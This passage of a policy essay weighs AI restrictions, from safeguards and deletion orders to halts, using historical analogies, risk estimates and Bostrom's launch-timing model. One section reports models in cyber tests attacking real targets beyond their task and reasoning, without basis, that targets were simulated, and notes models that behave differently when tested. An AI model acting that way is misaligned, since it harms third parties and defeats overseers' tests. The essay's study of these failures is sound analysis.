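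In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to rivalry between states. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without slowing progress. They draw on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable. A government that expects to withstand whatever its rival builds has less reason to attack the rival's data centres, so the strategy is an alternative to MAIM's threats of sabotage.

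### The case that these measures will fail

Sceptics point out that anyone with a model's weights can alter them. A filter that runs on a company's servers does not protect a downloaded copy, and fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of the safeguards that developers build into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. If that gap persists, safeguards on a closed model will keep a new ability away from attackers for about a year, until someone publishes an equally capable model. Data filtering would last longer, but only if every developer that publishes weights used it. For the most dangerous abilities, design-based measures therefore need support from an institutional measure, such as a licence for releasing weights.

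Scher and colleagues argue for their treaty partly on the ground that attack may outpace defence. In cybersecurity, much depends on how fast people install patches. The automated attackers that Google discovered worked backwards from published patches to find the flaws they fixed. If attackers need one day to write an attack and a hospital needs thirty to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. Better tools for finding flaws will not help the hospital much unless it can also install patches faster. In the longer run, defenders have an advantage because they can test their own software before releasing it.

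Biology is less favourable to defenders. Nobody can update people's immune systems overnight, and a vaccine designed in days still has to go through trials and manufacture. Screening and early detection can make attacks harder to carry out and limit their size, but they may not prevent every one. The premise seems plausible for biological weapons and for the next few years of cybersecurity, but it is much weaker as a claim about all technologies for all time.

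The remaining premise, that developers cannot yet guarantee how their models will behave, has the best evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs in AISI's July test. The model's training was not enough to keep it within its task, and vetting the user would not have helped, since the user was AISI. The test was run without the cyber safeguards that protect the public version, Fable 5, so it does not show that Fable 5 would have acted the same way.

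UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) treats the model's alignment and the test's weak security as separate problems. UK AISI researchers recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the same kind of behaviour in an OpenAI model, again with the cyber filters off, at a higher rate than in two of its predecessors.

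More testing would help developers find such faults but could not prove that none remain. RESI, a nonprofit institute that wants to make superintelligence safe by design, makes this point about testing in general. Even in the simplest case, where tests are independent, a model that fails 0.3% of the time would pass 1,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time. At a million tasks a day, it would fail about 3,000 times a day. Real tests are even less informative if the model recognises them and behaves differently.

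Developers state their conclusions as likelihoods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It says safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. This level of assurance may be acceptable for today's models, which people can still shut down, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a system that nobody could stop. RESI hopes to find designs with guarantees that engineers can analyse in advance, as they do in cryptography, but it is still looking for them.

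### Which harsher measures these could replace

For most cybercrime, and for accidents with today's agents, safer design and resilience could replace a ban. The damage is usually recoverable, developers can fix a filter that fails, and a ban would take useful tools away from defenders. Restricting what agents can reach is also easy. AISI's agents could not have attacked anyone on the live internet without access to it, and the institute has since stopped giving agents that access by default.

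For biological weapons, the measures could probably replace a ban on general-purpose models if developers and governments combined them. If data filtering, vetted access and DNA screening each stopped 90% of would-be attackers independently, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. A skilled group would do better, because the abilities that defeat one barrier help with the others. And if someone published the weights of a highly capable, unfiltered model, only DNA screening would still work. Governments would therefore need the power to stop such a release, even if they did not restrict development.

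These measures could not replace a halt, or a regulator's refusal to license a project, for a system that could permanently escape human control. Filters and monitoring are useful when people can notice a failure and correct it, but with such a system, the first failure might end their ability to make corrections. Non-agentic designs or provable guarantees might eventually change this, but a developer would have to demonstrate them before building the system.

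They also do little to prevent one company or state from gaining overwhelming power. Vetted access could even worsen the problem, because the developer decides who may use its strongest model and always has access itself. Resilience helps more, because a country with secure infrastructure and nuclear forces that could survive an AI-enabled attack would be harder to dominate.

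## Whether destruction also forecloses beneficial uses

Filters and vetted access leave most uses of AI in place, but destroying data centres or models may not. A measure against dangerous AI forecloses beneficial uses when it also removes something they depend on. How much a destructive measure forecloses depends on whether it destroys a building, chips, a model's weights or the knowledge of how to build a model.

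### Buildings, chips, weights and knowledge

| What someone destroys | Uses that end | How long the loss lasts | What brings the uses back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One building | Services with no copy elsewhere | Days for most, longer if data is lost | Moving the work, then rebuilding |
| Most of the world's AI chips | Whatever users can no longer afford | Months to years | New chips from the factories |
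| Every copy of a model's weights | Everything that runs on that model | Weeks to months, if the developer can retrain it | Data, methods and chips for a new training run |
| Knowledge of how to build AI | None at first, then more as systems age | Possibly decades | Rediscovery |

Destroying a data center mainly hurts people who have no copy of their data elsewhere, like the customers who lost services for days after the Gulf strikes. Losing every copy of a model's weights is worse for people who rely on the model, even if the developer soon trains a replacement. The replacement will not behave exactly like the old model, so a hospital that had tested the old one on its own patients would have to repeat the tests.

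Knowledge is the hardest of the four to destroy because it is in published papers and the heads of thousands of people, but it can be lost over time. In the 2000s, American nuclear engineers found they could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, because few records survived and most of the experts had left. They needed years and tens of millions of dollars to recover the process.

A rough way to estimate the loss is

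lost benefit = yearly value × share that no substitute can replace × years until the use returns

Suppose an AI service for reading scans is worth £10 million a year to a group of hospitals. If a fire destroys the data centre and the service moves elsewhere in four days, the hospitals lose about £110,000. If someone deletes every copy of the model and retraining takes six months, they lose £5 million. But if an older model can do 90% of the job in the meantime, the loss falls to £500,000. Anyone claiming that destruction would foreclose some benefit therefore needs to estimate how long the use would be gone and what people would do instead.

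### The argument from lost benefits

The argument against destruction on these grounds has four premises:

1. Beneficial and harmful uses of AI depend on the same chips and models.
2. Destroying those chips and models ends the beneficial uses.
3. The beneficial uses are valuable enough to matter.
4. A narrower measure could remove the danger and spare them.

If all four are true, destruction fails the necessity test. If the narrower measure would remove only part of the danger, the loss of beneficial uses counts in the balancing step instead.

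Destroying AI chips to prevent misuse would take more from harmless users than from dangerous ones. Both mostly rely on the same chips and models, but misuse may need only a few chips, while serving hundreds of millions of ordinary users takes a huge number. If an attack destroyed 90% of the world's AI chips, the price of using the rest would rise, and a school or small clinic would probably stop paying long before a criminal group that expected to make millions.

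If a dangerous model has not been trained yet, a government could in principle prevent its training by breaking up the largest clusters of chips. Because training needs far more chips than inference, this could still leave enough for everything people already do with AI.

However, an attacker cannot control how the owner uses what is left. Suppose a company uses 66% of its chips for research on new models and 34% to serve customers, and an attack destroys 66% of the total. The company could stop its research and keep serving all its customers. It could also cut the customers off and use the remaining chips for research, especially if it feared falling behind a rival. The attack would then have ended the beneficial uses while only slowing the dangerous one. An enforceable limit on research compute, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would avoid this problem.

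### Thalidomide

Governments and companies have faced similar choices about other dangerous things, and the results support both sides. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany in November 1961.

In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave thalidomide to a leprosy patient who could not sleep. A painful inflammation caused by the disease cleared up within days. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for this complication in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006. Patients can get it only through a programme that requires precautions against pregnancy.

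Withdrawing thalidomide was plainly right, because doctors had safer sedatives. The withdrawal did not foreclose the drug's later uses, because chemists still knew how to make it. If somebody had been able to erase that knowledge in 1961, nobody weighing the decision would have counted the loss of future treatments for leprosy and cancer. This is a good reason to withdraw a dangerous product without trying to eliminate all means of making it again.

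Because thalidomide remained available, more children were born with the same defects in Brazil, where leprosy is more common and doctors kept prescribing the drug for it. Keeping a model's weights is more dangerous than this comparison suggests, because a thief can copy stolen weights without limit, whereas a stolen box of pills can harm only as many people as there are pills.

### Essential uses under the Montreal Protocol

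The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, shows how a ban can allow valuable uses. Developed countries stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for most purposes at the start of 1996. A government could ask the other parties to exempt a use that was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, if there was no acceptable alternative.

Asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine, qualified for exemptions. The exemptions shrank as inhalers with other propellants became available. American companies had to stop selling the most common CFC inhaler at the end of 2008. Patients kept their treatment, but many paid more because the cheap generic versions disappeared.

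Exemptions work when harm accumulates gradually. If inhalers account for 2% of CFC emissions, exempting them from a ban leaves roughly 2% of the damage. Some harms from AI, such as spam, also accumulate this way. But if a model could escape human control, a single exempted project could cause the whole catastrophe. An exemption for medical AI would therefore have to depend on what the system can do, since a medical purpose does not make a highly capable general model safe.

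### Converting chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, let countries convert some weapons plants to peaceful purposes instead of destroying them. According to the United Nations, 14 countries declared 97 production facilities, and by the end of 2018 they had destroyed or converted every one. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, reports that 74 were destroyed and 23 converted, and that seven of the converted sites are still under international monitoring.

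A country that wanted to convert a plant had to show a compelling need and destroy the plant's specialised equipment. The converted plant also had to be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other civilian chemical plant. Governments used this narrower measure instead of demolition at nearly a quarter of the sites, and international inspectors could check the result.

The owner of a data centre can switch its chips from training a dangerous model to forecasting the weather without rebuilding anything, but can switch them back just as quickly. The data centre has no equivalent of a specialised reactor vessel that inspectors could watch someone cut up. Conversion would work only if inspectors could keep checking what the chips were doing, or if the owner removed the fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model together.

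### The last stocks of smallpox virus

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The only known stocks of the live virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. According to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*, the Assembly in 1996 set a date for destroying them and has repeatedly postponed it to allow research on countermeasures.

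Each delay in destroying the smallpox virus was supposed to be limited. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary" retention because the research would not be finished that year. KFF reports that in 2011 the United States proposed another five years and the Assembly agreed to three after two days of heated debate. The American laboratory still held the virus when a WHO team inspected it from 27 April to 1 May 2026 (WHO, 2026). WHO carries out these inspections every two years. According to its *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, a committee oversees all research that uses the live virus.

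The case for keeping the smallpox stocks depends on which research requires them. In Ferber's *Smallpox debate flares again*, Cathy Laughlin, a virologist at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, says that an antiviral drug and a safer vaccine would be harder to develop without live virus. If terrorists already had the virus, destroying the official stocks would leave everyone else less prepared. In The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?*, the commentator Williams argues for destruction and considers the intact virus largely redundant for research. Scientists have sequenced many strains and can make the important proteins in a laboratory. Williams accepts that the chance of an escape is small but does not think the stocks are worth that risk.

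Two later events complicated both positions. In 2014 workers clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, so nobody can be sure that destroying the official stocks would destroy the last of the virus. A few years later Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post, and someone could probably rebuild smallpox the same way.

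If people can rebuild the virus, destroying it forecloses less research but also gives less protection. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps its data and methods can retrain a deleted model, so users and anyone who wanted to misuse it lose it only temporarily. Defenders of destruction cannot dismiss the lost benefits as temporary while treating the removal of the danger as permanent, unless something stops people from rebuilding the dangerous systems but not the beneficial ones.

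Supervised storage has kept research possible for decades, with no known escape from either repository since the Assembly set its first deadline. But it depends on having very few copies in very few places. A developer might be able to guard an unreleased model similarly, but not one whose weights are public.

### Orders to delete AI models

American regulators have been ordering companies to destroy AI models since 2019, though on a much smaller scale than anyone proposes for dangerous AI. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after orders to hand over illegal profits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, first used it against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company had already gone out of business, so the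 order probably prevented very few beneficial uses.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is a better test. The FTC found that it had trained face recognition software on users' photographs without proper consent. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the 2021 settlement gave Everalbum ninety days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data. In January 2022 the company, renamed Paravision, confirmed that it had done so. It kept selling face recognition, so the order seems to have removed particular models without ending the useful activity.

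Later orders depended less on how a model was made or how much harm it did. In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app that collected children's data. They paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models developed with it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) warns that such orders may become standard even when models are "not the real issue". In 2023 the FTC required Amazon's camera company Ring to delete algorithms derived from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

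The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further, because the FTC objected to both the data and the company's use of face recognition in its shops. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties that had received the data to delete models trained on it. Margot Kaminski lists further orders against the education company Edmodo and the antivirus company Avast in her review of the scholarship for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new work. None of these orders removed a leading general-purpose model.

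#### The dispute over proportionality

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that the FTC has in effect followed a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company loses the whole model if any of the training data was illegal. If a developer unlawfully copied 1,000 of the ten million documents it used, deleting the model would also remove what the other 9,999,000 contributed and end every use customers had found for the model. In an earlier paper, *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) considers deletion likely to be disproportionate in cases such as the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI.

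Wilf-Townsend proposes a test in which a court would ask how much of the model's value came from the illegal data. If very little did, deletion might still be appropriate, depending on how culpable the company was, how the hardships compared, and whether a milder remedy such as retraining or filtering would work. Kaminski objects that courts would struggle to value the data's contribution. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on the harm.

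*Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, defends remedies that reach the model itself, because a company that has to delete only the stolen files keeps the ability it gained from them and so benefits from breaking the law. This concern about deterrence is serious, but it justifies taking away the advantage, which does not always require destroying the model. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) suggests narrower remedies. A court could disable only the affected component, order continuing royalties, or bar the company from using the model for as long as lawful development would have taken. If the infringement saved eight months, customers would lose the model for eight months. The paper reserves destruction for exceptional cases, such as wilful and continued infringement.

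Engineers can make narrow deletion easier if they plan for it. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes dividing the training data among several smaller models and averaging their outputs. A developer with twenty such models who was ordered to remove one batch of data could drop the model trained on it and keep the other nineteen. The method has to be in place before training, and small models trained on part of the data usually perform worse than one large model. The method also suits privacy and copyright cases better than dangerous abilities, which may come from combining harmless material spread across all twenty models.

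Christina Lee, the other scholar Kaminski reviews, distinguishes deletion as a penalty for illegal data from deletion as a kind of product recall. A recall requires only that the product be hazardous, not that its maker did anything wrong, so it fits dangerous AI much better. Recalls usually escalate from warning labels and small repairs to stopping sales and paying refunds. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes a similar repair in medicine. After outside investigators found flaws in a sepsis-prediction model used in several hundred American hospitals, its maker, Epic, replaced it with a redesigned version and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

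Lee worries mainly about innocent third parties. Thousands of businesses may build products on one general-purpose model, and deleting it would break all those products, while the company that caused the harm might be elsewhere in the supply chain and lose little. Lee accepts that deletion can still be justified if the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great. People who fear catastrophic AI believe the potential harm from the most powerful models is that great.

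For those models, the choice between deletion and a ban on use depends on whether the owner can be trusted to keep the weights secure. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an analysis of copyright law, observes that destroying an infringing model adds little to a permanent injunction "except for irreversibility". That is a good argument for an injunction when the only worry is that the company will use the model. When the worry is theft, deletion does more, because an injunction leaves the weights in existence to be stolen.

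*The Law of Stop* (2026) likewise argues that destruction is most useful where the danger is in the weights, but that the main difficulty is verifying it. The FTC's order against Everalbum relied on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Such a statement may be enough for a business that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator, but it would be weak protection against a government or company that secretly wanted to keep a dangerous model.

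### What people already gain from AI

How much benefit a broad measure would remove depends on what existing AI does for people, and some of that has now been measured. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research.

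The users estimated these figures themselves, and most of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent users may be overrepresented. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. If the seven hours saved do not already account for this checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves a little over five.

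Saving time also does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory can test only ten ideas a year, an AI system that gives it a hundred ideas instead of twenty helps only if the ten it tests are better as a result.

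Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general-purpose models to help with analysis, code and writing, and specialised models to make predictions in a particular field. The two kinds complement each other, so destroying every general-purpose model would make the specialised ones less useful even if they were spared. Exempting narrow medical AI from destruction would therefore save only part of the medical benefit.

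In medicine, the largest measured advantage comes from simulated cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a system that imitates a panel of experts, deciding what to ask the patient, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results come in. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on more typical emergency cases.

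| Who made the diagnosis | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | – |
| Physicians without them | 22% | – |
| Physicians (emergency set) | – | 47% |

A version designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The gap between the system and the physicians is large, but Microsoft tested physicians individually, and in a hospital a team of specialists would often handle such cases. The study also did not measure whether anyone got better treatment or lived longer. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has given no start date.

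Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports on a study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, published in *Science* in April, in which OpenAI's o1 was better than doctors at diagnosis. Part of the study used 76 real emergency-room cases. o1 dates from 2024 and is far behind the best current systems. Halting new development would therefore preserve this benefit, but destroying the chips or the weights could remove it.

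These studies establish that existing AI is useful enough to count in the balancing step, but they do not yet show how many more people would die without it. Finding out would require comparing outcomes over time for patients whose doctors have AI and patients whose doctors do not.

### Benefits that do not exist yet

Many of the benefits people hope for from AI would come from systems that nobody has built, and the evidence for those benefits is weaker. In a survey by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 250 respondents were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Their answers are forecasts, and the study came from OpenAI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report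 2026* (2026), advances in AI do not automatically lead to scientific progress, because testing results in the laboratory is still slow and expensive.

Some future benefits do not need better models, however. Hospitals have barely begun to use existing diagnostic systems, and adopting them could take years. That adoption could continue under a halt to development, but not if existing systems were widely destroyed.

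Suppose that AI saves 1,000 lives a year for the next five years. Suppose also that in the five years after that, once hospitals have adopted existing models, AI would save 5,000 lives a year, or 8,000 with a better model.

| Response over ten years | Lives saved by AI | Lives lost compared with no restriction |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 45,000 | 0 |
| Halt that keeps existing models | 30,000 | 15,000 |
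| Destruction that ends AI use for ten years | 0 | 45,000 |

In this example, destruction leads to three times as many lives lost as a halt, and much of the difference comes from benefits that existing models have not yet delivered. The loss from a halt depends entirely on the better model, which might arrive late or perform worse than expected. Opponents of destruction can therefore show that it would do great harm without relying on the grandest predictions, such as life extension from superintelligence. Opponents of a halt rely much more on predictions about future models.

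### If a catastrophe would end every benefit

Supporters of drastic measures can reply that human extinction would rule out every benefit of AI, along with everything else people value, whereas a patient who loses a diagnostic tool can still see a doctor. On this view, someone who objects to destruction because of its effect on medicine has misunderstood what is at stake.

The reply is correct about the size of the loss, but every measure that prevents the catastrophe also prevents that loss. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 10% with no restriction, 4% with a halt, and 3% with a halt plus the destruction of most AI chips. The halt accounts for six of the seven percentage points of reduction. Destroying the chips adds one point, which is the only benefit to weigh against the loss of existing uses. That point could still be worth more than all those uses if the estimate is sound. People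 who take extinction very seriously wrote the treaty, but they chose to keep the chips.

Destruction would also take AI tools away from people defending against other dangers. That loss has to be subtracted from the last percentage point of risk reduction before the remainder is compared with the lost benefits.

The case for deletion is strongest for a dangerous model that nobody has released. No hospital or business relies on it yet, so deleting its weights would foreclose only future benefits, and there may still be few enough copies to find. If tests showed that such a model could not be controlled and its developer could not protect it from theft, deletion could be proportionate even though bombing the data centre that held it would not be. The developer could delete the weights itself, under inspection, and the chips would remain available to other users.

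## How much danger justifies how much restriction

Whether a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs the benefits people get from AI depends on how to weigh unlikely but enormous losses. The simplest method is the expected-value rule, which multiplies each loss by its probability. A restriction is worthwhile if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > cost of the restriction

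Suppose again that a ten-year halt would lead to 15,000 deaths that better medical AI would have prevented, and that destroying existing systems would lead to 45,000. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people. The halt then passes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 15,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about two in a million. Destruction passes if it lowers that chance by about four in a million more than the halt does.

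Unlike Alexy's formula, this rule distinguishes extinction from an accident that kills thousands. But nobody can measure a change of two in a million, so almost any restriction could pass if its supporters only had to claim it would cause such a change.

The rule also requires the measure to lower the risk on balance. Suppose a strike on a data centre has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by two, because the victim might rebuild in secret and take fewer precautions. On average the strike raises the risk by 0.2 percentage points, so it fails this requirement no matter how terrible extinction would be.

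A measure's effect also depends on who else adopts it. Fortune (2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If one company's withdrawal would lower the risk from 20% to 19.9%, but an agreement among all of them would lower it to 10%, the same danger could justify the agreement without justifying the withdrawal.

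### Expert estimates of the risk

AI researchers call a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated 10% to 20%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

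These people are estimating different things. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and many others have no date. Some statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, but that is not a forecast that they will build it that way.

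Surveys cover more people than journalists quote. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if someone develops AI that outperforms people at every task. Opinions may have changed since AI agents attacked real targets in the summer of 2026.

Hinton has said that anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is "really just making a wild guess". There are no past AI catastrophes to check these guesses against, so a government should not treat 10% as a measurement. It can still calculate whether a restriction would be worthwhile at 1% and at 30%, and if the answer is the same at both, it does not need to know which figure is right.

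### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the losses from a halt would be enormous, because superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, and about 170,000 people die every day without it. The discussion so far has treated those losses as small compared with extinction. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, whereas critics compare it to Russian roulette.

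Bostrom's paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. It considers only people already alive. If their chance of dying each year is a constant m, they can expect to live another 1/m years. Bostrom assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, so their yearly risk, m₀, is 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and they could expect to live roughly another 1,400 years.

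Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after a successful launch. Launching gives people more quality-adjusted years if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranging gives

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If the quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, so launching would increase life expectancy even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence extended life only from 40 more years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good.

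### How long to wait

In practice people could also launch later, after more safety research. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but exposes everyone to a 2.5% chance of dying from something else first. In Bostrom's model, it is best to wait until these effects balance. Rearranging his formula shows that this happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should take place once the risk is down to 19%. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

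| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at which waiting stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

When research is very slow, an early launch is often better because waiting gains little. A long wait is also unnecessary when research is very fast. The longest waits are best when research moves at a moderate speed or the starting risk is extremely high.

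The results depend heavily on assumptions that no safety test can check. Suppose the risk is 50% and research does nothing to lower it. In the basic model, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it, the best choice is never to launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

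Bostrom then drops the assumption that research reduces risk at a steady rate. Once a system is ready to deploy, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their work, so he expects rapid progress for months, slower progress for another year or so, and eventually very little. The best plan in many of these scenarios is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

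Bostrom's pause is almost the reverse of the MIRI treaty, which would stop development before anyone had a dangerous AI system. The pause would come when researchers could learn the most, but also when a thief could steal a finished system. It therefore suits a developer that can keep its weights secure and the system contained. If the system might escape during testing, part of the risk of catastrophe comes before the launch decision, and Bostrom's model omits that part.

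### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom does not treat these results as policy recommendations, partly because governments might manage a pause badly. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. Development could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret programmes. A national security exemption could push the work into the military, where it would have less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous.

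He also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent, or that the system for enforcing it could push society towards totalitarianism. The vetoes in the MIRI treaty could make its pause permanent, but its limits on research would make sudden progress after the pause less likely.

Bostrom finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause cannot last forever, because it ends when a competitor catches up, but current leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks the two governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest centres were idle. He lists the dangers of a pause without estimating their probabilities, so his list gives governments reasons to design a pause carefully but does not establish that continuing is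 safer.

### Objections to the model

The model leaves out future generations. Suppose that a ten-year halt would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that a successful superintelligence would have prevented every death during those years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the halt would allow about 620 million deaths. It would save 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, so it would not be justified. Counting another 100 billion people who might be born later raises the expected benefit to 1.08 billion lives, which would justify the halt. The result changes at about 54 billion future people, or roughly four centuries of births at the present rate.

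Bostrom is open about this omission. In 2003 he showed that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction and all future people count. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the omission lets Bostrom promote reckless conclusions while disowning them as the mere result of a chosen perspective. Bostrom replied to similar criticism on a forum that he would not endorse that perspective all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable defence of a philosophy paper, but a government that used the 97% figure as its limit would be treating that component as the whole view.

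Leaving out future people also makes the model treat very different disasters as equal. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies, so a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone scores the same as one certain to kill half of humanity. Only the second leaves survivors who could have children. Yet few people would accept the certain death of 4 billion others in exchange for a longer life.

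Another objection is that the model assumes the benefits. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could extend life to 1,400 years, but the limit on risk stays high even under moderate doubt. If a successful launch had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, they would get 176 years on average, and the limit would be 77%. With a 1% chance, the limit would be 25%.

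The limits stay high because the model gives a person's thousandth year the same value as their next one. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he adds modest risk aversion, the best waits become longer but the general pattern holds. Stronger risk aversion can change the answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs a risk of immediate extinction against much faster economic growth. In its model, a highly risk-averse society could tolerate almost no extinction risk, while a less risk-averse one would accept far more.

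The model also has only two outcomes, death and a good life. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that an AI that obeys a few powerful people could leave everyone else in inescapable servitude. A technically successful launch could then be worse for most people than never launching.

Häggström's most serious objection is that a company launching superintelligence would risk the lives of people who have not agreed to it, whereas a surgeon's patient has consented to the risk. He thinks the company should first get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but not of everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. Bostrom answers that a patient needs an analysis of the risks no matter who makes the final decision.

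People would have good reasons to disagree about whether to launch superintelligence. If a successful launch added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with eight years left would gain years on average at any risk of death below 71%, while a child with 65 years left would gain only if the risk were below 24%. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. A halt also imposes a risk without consent, on patients who might have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner, so Häggström's majority vote would have to cover halting as well as launching.

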